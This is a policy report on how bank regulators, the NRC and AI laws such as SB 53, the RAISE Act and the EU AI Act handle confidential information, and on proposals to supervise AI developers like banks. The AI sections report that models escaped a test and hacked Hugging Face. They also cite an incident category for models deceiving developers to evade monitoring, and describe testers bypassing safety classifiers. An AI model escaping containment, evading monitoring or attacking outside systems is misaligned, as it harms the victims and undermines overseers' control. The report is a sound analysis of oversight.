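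The public learned in stages how serious the breach was. On 26 February the OCC (2025) first reported a "limited number" of affected accounts and no sign of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the breach was a major incident because the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Rodney Hood, then the acting Comptroller, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings". The OCC criticises banks for leaving such findings unresolved, and Hood's promise suggests that somebody in the agency may have noticed the weakness earlier.

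None of these notices reported that anyone had used the emails against a bank. That is only mildly reassuring, because a share trader or foreign government could profit from a supervisor's private opinion of a bank without leaving a trace.

### Banks stopped sending files

*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. Banking Dive, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Bank of America did the same. Citigroup continued to share information as before. It was under a public OCC enforcement order at the time, though a source told Banking Dive that the bank did not usually email classified material.

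Some banks had learned the extent of the breach from the press. They worried that the stolen emails might describe weak points in their networks or mention national security letters, which are secret demands for customer records that investigators send in terrorism and espionage cases. By mid-April the OCC had not told them whether the emails included cybersecurity information.

Examiners already working inside the banks kept their access, so examinations could continue even though the banks refused to use one channel. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, nevertheless told Robertson and colleagues that the pause showed a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's examination authority. The OCC's own staff added to the confusion. In *Data Security (Joint Trades)* (2025), the securities industry association SIFMA and three other trade groups told the Treasury that some examiners kept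 requesting sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating.

Separately from the OCC's email problems, a vulnerability affected its BankNet portal for banks and eight related systems. One of these was the Large File Transfer system, which many banks use to send examination material. The OCC later brought all nine back online and said the vulnerability had not spread to other systems.

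### Too many readers inside the agencies

Insiders can also expose the secrets a regulator holds. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declared a major breach that affected 46 institutions and about 256,000 consumers. The person who caused it had access to documents unrelated to their job.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general, who also covers the Bureau, found similar conditions at the Federal Reserve. The inspector general's *Results of Scoping of the Evaluation of the Board’s Practices and Controls* (2026) examined OASIS, the platform where examiners store their work. About 2,500 employees had access to OASIS in July 2025. Staff who supervised either of two groups of large and foreign institutions, 181 in all, could open files on both groups, whether or not they needed them. Examiners could put the most sensitive documents in restricted folders, but had set these up for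 only 193 of 2,755 examinations and other supervisory events, about 7%.

Staff explained, sensibly, that access was open because examiners often review the same topic at several banks and need to compare them. The inspector general replied that this did not justify letting everyone see everything. The managers of OASIS had already conceded in December 2024 that open access did too little to limit the damage from a breach. The Federal Reserve expects to finish tightening access by June 2027.

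In July 2026 the inspector general also concluded that the Federal Reserve Board was not managing insider risks effectively (Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026)).

### The joint statement of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the three banking agencies announced a common way to handle the most dangerous documents. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives four examples of "highly sensitive information":

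- diagrams of a bank's computer networks;
- detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in;
- technical details of specific weaknesses in a bank's computer controls;
- plans for who will succeed the bank's leaders.

Under the OCC's statement *Examinations* (2026), a bank must point out which of the requested documents it considers highly sensitive. The examiners discuss these with the bank, then decide whether they agree and how to protect each document. They can read it on the bank's premises, view it remotely on the bank's own system, accept a redacted or summarised version, or restrict who sees the copy they take. A bank that disagrees with the decision can raise it with the agency, but the statement gives it no rights that a court would enforce. The approach applies to both small and large banks.

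Examiners keep access to everything. The Federal Reserve promised in *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), which announced the statement, that the agencies would have access to the information "at all times during an examination". If examiners decide after reading a document that the official record needs it, they can take a copy with their superiors' approval. A redacted version or a summary may be enough if it meets the legal requirements.

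The agencies also promised to tell banks about any material compromise of confidential supervisory information (CSI) within 72 hours. The press release says the 72 hours run from "discovery", but under the statement they start only once the agency has reason to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. That second step can take months. The OCC confirmed the intrusion on 12 February 2025, and on 14 April it was still working through the emails to find out whose information they contained. Under the 2026 promise, it could have waited those two months before notifying a bank and still met the deadline. Banks, by comparison, have 36 hours to report a serious computer incident to the agencies.

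The statement would also have protected only some of the exposed material from the intruders. It covers documents a bank hands over for an examination, and its examples mostly concern computer security. The OCC's emails included information about banks' finances and the agency's own non-public information. Supervisors have to write down their opinions, and reading a bank's files in place does not keep those opinions off the agency's computers.

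### What the industry wants next

Trade groups welcomed the joint statement. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance* said the joint statement reduced risk "without compromising supervisory effectiveness". But in its 2025 letter the industry had also asked regulators, among other things, to purge the highly sensitive files they already hold and to suspend requests for information after a breach, and the joint statement commits them to neither.

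The same month, nine trade associations published their own framework, SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026). They want examiners to read most of the sensitive material on systems the bank controls. Their list includes capital plans, board papers and internal audit results, which make up much of an ordinary examination, so the agencies' exception for a few dangerous documents would become normal practice.

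The associations would allow even less for some subjects. They want banks to discuss planned mergers only in oral briefings, and to do the same for computer security wherever possible. They also say that banks should not share penetration test results, detailed network diagrams or the locations of data centres, although a table at the end of the framework limits this to information that would pose significant operational risks if exploited. They would keep succession plans secret too, because they say the harm from a leak outweighs "any examiner's need-to-know". The agencies included three of these items among their own examples of information that examiners may read with extra care.

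SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* defends these requests by arguing that examiners should focus on material risks, such as interest-rate risk, and seldom need such fine detail. This is a fair objection to collecting every configuration file, but a weak one to collecting penetration test results. Examiners are supposed to check a bank's summary of its own defences, and the test results are among the best evidence for doing so.

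### Does reading in place weaken an examination?

Examiners read banks' books on the premises long before they could download them, so having to read documents on site need not make an examiner less independent. Independence depends more on who controls the conditions of access.

The associations recommend software that records what each examiner views and blocks copying. A record of views would help trace a leak, but it would also show the bank which pages an examiner kept returning to. That would reveal more about the examiner's concerns than the list of requested documents, which the agencies already treat as confidential.

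Reading a document on site without keeping a copy weakens the examiners' record less for network diagrams than for financial documents. Examiners' notes can usually capture what is wrong with a network's layout, but financial documents often matter because they change. If examiners had seen Silicon Valley Bank's August 2022 stress test only on the bank's screen, they would have had to prove from notes that the test's assumptions later changed. An oral briefing leaves even less to check, because the bank can later dispute what its managers said.

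Later reviewers also need supervisors' records. The Federal Reserve and its inspector general both relied heavily on them when reviewing Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Letting supervisors take copies with a superior's approval solves much of this problem, as long as superiors approve readily. But requiring another approval would not have helped the bank's hesitant supervisors act faster.

Neither the agencies nor the trade groups have published a comparison of examinations done with and without copies, so the Bank Policy Institute's claim that supervision loses nothing is still untested.

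### Mishandled safeguards information

The NRC has strict rules for storing and sharing safeguards information (SGI), and its staff have often broken them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Protection of Safeguards Information* (2012) counted 95 recorded "releases" between March 2005 and October 2011. A release is any failure to protect SGI properly, such as leaving a document on a desk or emailing it to an authorised colleague without the right precautions. Many releases therefore did not expose SGI to an unauthorised reader, and the audit does not give the number that did.

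Staff reported 56 of the 95 cases on the day they happened, but ten took more than a month to come to light, four of them more than 100 days. The yearly figures jump in 2008, though this may reflect changes in record-keeping more than in behaviour, since the office that logged most of the later cases has no cases on record from before that year.

The auditors had to add up the total themselves. Employees could report a release to any of five offices, depending on which directive they followed. Four offices kept separate records and the fifth kept none, so managers could not tell whether the same mistake was recurring.

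The audit found similar disorder among the employees who decide whether a document contains SGI. Auditors interviewed 46 people on the official list, of whom 16 did not know they were on it and 21 had never made such a decision. Another 137 people could create SGI documents in the NRC's electronic system without being on the list. The agency found proper training records for only 17 of them and downgraded the other 120 to read-only access. The NRC broadly accepted the findings. The figures are 15 years old, so they cannot show how well the agency protects SGI today.

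In one case from the audit, an outsider who wanted to comment on a draft technical document asked in May 2011 to see the SGI behind it. The employee responsible found no instructions for such requests, so she sought advice, had the outsider sign a confidentiality agreement and allowed the reading only at NRC headquarters. The auditors knew of no resulting problem, but they gave much of the credit to her experience and caution.

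### Fixed rules or case-by-case flags?

The NRC uses a fixed list to classify dangerous documents and sets binding rules for handling them. The banking agencies instead give four examples and leave each bank to flag the information it is concerned about.

Flagging works for banks with different systems, and it can cover new kinds of documents without a new regulation. But it relies on the judgement of the bank, which has an interest in the result. A bank can flag a document because it is embarrassing, and a small bank with few security specialists may fail to flag one that would help a burglar. Two examination teams could also treat the same kind of document differently, although the agencies plan to train their examiners to prevent this. The statement also has no equivalent of the harm test for SGI, a test that succession plans would be unlikely to pass.

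Fixed rules avoid some of these disputes, but the NRC audit shows that they don't prevent carelessness. They can also become too rigid. The NRC has proposed letting staff view SGI over a network, which is close to what the banking agencies mean by viewing a file on the bank's system.

### Copying files or inspecting them in place

The OCC breach is a reason for agencies to keep fewer copies of documents whose technical details would help an attacker, because intruders in an agency's email cannot read a network diagram that never left the bank. The breach at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is instead a reason to let fewer employees open the copies an agency does keep.

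These incidents do not show that files are safer with the firms, because hackers attack banks too. In late 2023 they stopped the US unit of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China from clearing many of its trades. But when each bank keeps its own files, one break-in exposes one bank's secrets instead of hundreds. Banks can keep their files without withholding penetration tests or giving oral briefings, because an examiner can read the full results on the bank's own system and take a copy of the pages that a finding depends on.

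## What must AI developers publish, and what do they tell governments in confidence?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose some of what they know about their models' dangers, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. Companies publish part of this information on their websites and send the rest to officials in confidence. Other sharing is mostly voluntary, including letting the US and British governments test new models.

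### What SB 53 makes public in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

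A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside testers, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models internally.

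The company chooses its own thresholds, but it must follow the framework it writes. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

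*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials the means to check them. Outsiders can also check what companies publish. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could not have made that complaint if the commitment had been confidential.

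A developer may black out parts of these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. But no official has to approve the redactions, and the Act does not require the developer to show the state the full version. A nuclear company that claims a trade secret must give the NRC the whole document and an affidavit, and the NRC decides whether to keep the material from the public.

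Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law counts as large. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### What California's Office of Emergency Services receives

Developers send the confidential reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through the web portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident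 qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

The Act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

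A near miss can qualify only if it involves this kind of deception. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This hack became public anyway, but a company could legally keep quiet about a similar one if the victim never noticed it.

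In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state's attorney general subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and then sued it in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A lawsuit can bring out documents that a company never had to report, although a judge may seal some of them.

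Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 gives the office's staff no power to inspect the model or the tests behind the summary, whereas a bank examiner who doubts a summary can ask for the loan files.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments. Under the current law, the public may learn nothing specific about a model that a company does not release, because the transparency report is due only when the company makes the model available to others. Giving an outside tester access does not trigger this requirement.

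### How California keeps the reports secret

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' warnings under SB 53's whistleblower rules are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason is that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That resembles the argument for protecting nuclear safeguards information (SGI). But the exemption covers the whole report whatever it contains, as exemption 8 does for a bank examination, so a harmless account of an embarrassing failure gets the same protection as a working method of attack.

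Officials may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The Act does not require them to share the incident reports, although CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor, but not the public, would see them. The office must limit access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

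Secrecy under SB 53 restricts the state much more than the developer. Nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from publishing its own incident report, whereas a bank may not publish its own examination report.

From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the Legislature and the governor, and SB 53 does not exempt it from public records requests, so the public should be able to read it too. It may contain little, because so few companies train models of this size that almost any detail could identify one of them, and because developers did not have to report even the Hugging Face hack.

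The reporting rules in CounselStack's copy of the codified law match those in the signed bill, but they may soon change. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and more openness about companies' use of AI to build new AI. The governor has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. More outsiders will hold developers' secrets as a result, so confidentiality rules for auditors will matter as well as those for officials.

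### New York's reports go to a bank supervisor

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

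The confidential reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can also write rules, so it could settle details that the Act leaves open. The department has long kept companies' weaknesses secret. New York's banking law makes the department's examination reports confidential unless its head decides that publishing them would serve justice and the public. The RAISE Act separately protects AI developers' reports, which the banking rule does not cover.

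Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they determine, or reasonably believe, that it has happened. Large developers will also send confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. All these reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to a summary by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

New York and California may both accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own. A developer that uses one in New York must send the same reports to the state's office at the same time. California can approve a federal standard that does not require reports to the state, in which case its emergency office might receive none.

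Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill as it stood in January. Large developers must also file disclosure statements and help cover the office's costs, much as banks pay for their own examinations. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* says the state's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

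Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states and argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

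In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Developers can decline to sign it, as Meta did that summer, but they must still obey the Act. A signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

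A signatory has between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. The limit is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as the theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt.

The public gets much less. Under the Code, a company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose commercial secrets. The Act separately requires a public summary of the material used to train each model.

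Article 78 of the Act governs how officials handle the rest. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets and source code, and must not undermine inspections or public security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

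Deleting the confidential information that developers give the AI Office would limit what an intruder could steal, and American banks have asked their regulators for similar deletion. But it could also leave too little evidence for a later review of the Office's work, like the one that followed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

Article 78 is less absolute than California's exemption. People in the EU can request Commission documents under a 2001 regulation on public access. Even when disclosure would damage a company's commercial interests, the Commission must consider whether an overriding public interest justifies releasing the document.

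Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion.

### Tests by the US and UK governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models by agreement with the developers. Neither is a regulator, and a company can refuse to take part.

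In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute did not explain in the announcement who would decide what to publish. Federal law settles part of that question. FOIA's exemption 4 can protect a company's confidential information in CAISI's files, and the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose it without authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their job.

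CAISI has more freedom with models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them.

Britain's AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor models to its tests. It said it would publish selected results, but leave out proprietary and security-sensitive information. In May 2024 it released results for five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers could not tell which companies had made them. By the end of that year, it and its American counterpart were publishing joint results for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

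On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published much more alarming results about two named OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Without help, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and the models did original security research to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

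The institute also disclosed three conditions that made the task easier: OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. These details let readers judge how far the result applies to a real company. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capabilities.

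Outsiders learn far less than this about a nuclear plant that fails a mock attack, because the NRC does not even name the plant. But the NRC can inspect a plant even if the owner dislikes what the agency publishes. The institute usually needs a developer's help to test a model without its safeguards, so it has a reason not to publish anything that would end that cooperation. There is no public evidence that this incentive has changed any of the institute's reports.

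Some government tests never needed a public verdict to be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Government testers found ways past them, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

Companies have also promised to alert governments without a test. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more protection than the company's second-lowest level. The commitment did not name the agency, and confidentiality rules differ between agencies.

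### Federal bills and the FTC's demands

Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53, so federal confidentiality rules for AI developers exist mostly in draft bills and older laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy whatever it needed to test their models, including source code and weights on request. No state law requires them to hand over anything so sensitive. A copy of the weights in a government system would be a target for thieves even if FOIA's exemption 4 kept it from the public.

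Anthropic had been circulating a different bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The draft would let outside evaluators test models without a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A contract could still bind an evaluator to secrecy, but an evaluator could not lose a licence for leaking a result. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would require evidence from inside the company. A judge would then have to decide how much of that evidence the public could see.

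The draft would also override some state laws. If these included SB 53, the public could lose the frameworks and transparency reports that developers now have to publish, unless the federal law replaced them. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its existing powers to demand safety documents. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

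In an investigation, the FTC can subpoena internal documents that no developer has to send to California. These documents are exempt from FOIA (15 U.S.C. 57b-2), though Congress can still get them. An FTC employee who makes them public without authority commits a crime and faces up to a year in prison.

However, the investigation is a poor substitute for regular reporting. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it may not pursue a danger that a company has described honestly. The public may also see nothing until the FTC files a complaint or announces a settlement, and the FTC could close the case without doing either.

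### What should developers disclose about internal models?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code all require some reporting on internal use, but let the developer decide much of the content. Jacob Charnock and three co-authors try to fill this gap in the 2026 paper that reported the classifier tests. They cover any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining its computer systems, even if customers can also use the model.

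For each subject, Charnock and colleagues suggest a general account for the public and a fuller one for regulators or trusted outsiders, such as the evaluation group METR:

| Subject | For the public | In confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | General measures of computing use; the model's relation to released models, after a short delay | Detailed computing use; the model's relation to released models, straight away |
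| Usage | Broad kinds of task, such as coding | Where in the training process the models work, and how independently |
| Safety measures | General or redacted descriptions | Specific monitoring systems and their weaknesses |
| Governance | Summaries of the company's rules | Which staff have access; details of audits |

If a company will not answer every question, they would prioritize these four. Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and how would it respond? How do its internal models differ in ability from its public ones? What safety measures apply to the internal models? What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how? A company could answer all four without giving a thief or a competitor much help.

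Developers would report after any significant change in how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. To save work, they could publish redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they already prepare for California. That would restore some of the openness that late amendments removed from SB 53.

The paper acknowledges that publication could backfire. A company that has to publish its failings may look for them less thoroughly, and news that a competitor is devoting more computing power to internal research could speed up the race between developers. A confidential report avoids most of the public embarrassment, but the regulator may still object to what it reads, and part of the report's purpose is to let it do so.

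Checking the reports is harder. The paper argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. This seems optimistic, since much of the record would be confidential and SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The paper also calls for stronger outside checks and cites a promising example, a risk assessment in which METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. For now, the paper leaves developers to decide which details they publish and which they share only in confidence.

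### The regimes side by side

The last column covers leaks by government staff, not a developer's failure to report. SB 53 sets no penalty for an official who leaks a report, so general state law applies.

| Regime | Who receives confidential information | Protection | What the public gets | Penalty for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Exemption from records requests; need-to-know access to internal-use summaries | Frameworks, transparency reports and, from 2027, an anonymised annual report | Misdemeanour if an official does it for money |
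| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exemption from records requests | Frameworks and transparency reports | Up to $10,000 and possible dismissal under state ethics law |
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office | Article 78 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports where necessary; summaries of training material | Staff discipline |
| UK testing | AI Security Institute | Terms agreed with the developer; exemptions in UK information law | Results the institute selects | Staff discipline; prosecution if official secrets law applies |
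| US testing | CAISI | Terms agreed with the developer; FOIA exemption 4 | Selected evaluations | Up to a year in prison and dismissal for leaking trade secrets |
| FTC investigation | FTC | Exemption from FOIA for subpoenaed documents | Any complaint or settlement | Up to a year in prison |

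## Who wants AI developers supervised like banks or reactors, and what do critics say?

California and New York require AI developers to report to officials but give those officials little power to check the reports. Several legal scholars and campaigners want governments to go further and supervise AI developers as they supervise banks. Anthropic's chief executive has also cited bank supervision as a precedent for his own plan. The main difference between the proposals is who could stop a dangerous model. Most leave open much of what supervisors would keep secret.

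### Wills's case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that AI supervisors should have the same broad discretion and access to information as bank examiners. He thinks this suits AI because officials can learn about the technology before they write detailed rules, which might otherwise be out of date almost immediately.

Under his plan, a statute would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Companies would send supervisors regular reports on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and monitor unreleased models. At first, supervisors might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a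 release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the hardest to establish in advance, as the record of bank supervision shows.

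Wills treats secrecy mainly as a security problem. He warns that hackers may target supervisors for what they know and wants strong protection against leaks and attacks, but his summary of the argument contains no rule for what supervisors should publish. His idea of spreading good practice is also difficult because so few companies train frontier models that a developer could often guess which competitor a recommendation came from.

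### Why supervise continuously?

Officials could use these powers in an occasional inspection, but the largest banks get much closer attention. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

The first argument for supervising AI developers the same way is that a company can learn to satisfy fixed reporting requirements without becoming safer. This is harder when a supervisor may ask unexpected questions. A dedicated team also learns how one complicated company works and whom to ask. Finally, AI developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models, although they may already have used those models internally for months. A yearly inspection could miss a danger that arose between visits.

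This kind of supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only if an accident would do great damage and there are few firms to watch. The United States has about 54 nuclear power plants, and perhaps three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI. The potential damage is harder to establish than the number of firms, because the worst AI accidents are still hypothetical.

Finance is a better guide than nuclear power to an AI supervisor's daily work, though nuclear power may look like the closer comparison because both it and AI could cause mass casualties. The NRC stations inspectors at reactors because the hazards there are physical. AI supervisors would mostly study documents, data and decisions, as bank supervisors do, and could do much of that remotely. British bank supervisors, for example, generally do not keep staff at the banks.

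AI supervisors might still examine a model's weights at the company, without taking a copy. They would want records of the model's reasoning, logs of its output, and sometimes a version without its usual refusals. They could learn a lot about safety from these, and would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Banking and nuclear power are supervised this way, but that does not prove that either industry needs it. Public fear of nuclear accidents, for example, may have led to more oversight than the risks justify.

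### Regulating companies instead of models

California's law and the EU's AI Act both use the computing power that went into a model to decide which duties apply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should instead cover companies, for instance any that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Dean Ball later joined the White House science office.

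Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators have to watch the bank itself. They think AI is more like banking, because a developer keeps changing its models and combining them with other software. Some dangers, such as a dishonest employee or a poorly guarded research secret, do not come from any particular model.

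Computing power is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. A law could instead cover models with dangerous abilities, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals, and report any big decision that might cause severe harm in between. Their proposal specifies whom to supervise, but leaves open how strict the rules should be and whether the disclosures should go to the public, the government or somebody else. They describe nuclear-style licences and constant inspection as the strictest end of the range, without endorsing them.

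### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would do this itself. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the non-profit METR had begun to receive access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

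The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would read that material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, but a bank examiner can force a bank to change and may not publish the findings, while METR, as Anthropic's evaluator, can publish its findings but cannot force the company to change. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation, along with testing and audits, risk assessments, and limits on the speed of AI progress.

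### Critics who reject the bank comparison

Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, rejects Amodei's comparison. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reported the comments she made to CNBC.

Her main reason is that bank examiners have power. They can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases the government can close it. Anthropic's evaluators have no legal power to stop the company from training or releasing a model. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security firm XBOW tests unreleased models, confirmed that evaluators have no veto, though they can make sure a company knows about a risk before it decides.

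Hill's second reason is that bank examiners work from a body of law that sets out what banks may not do, where examiners have discretion and what follows from a serious finding. AI has no equivalent, and she thinks letting supervisors act without standards would not work.

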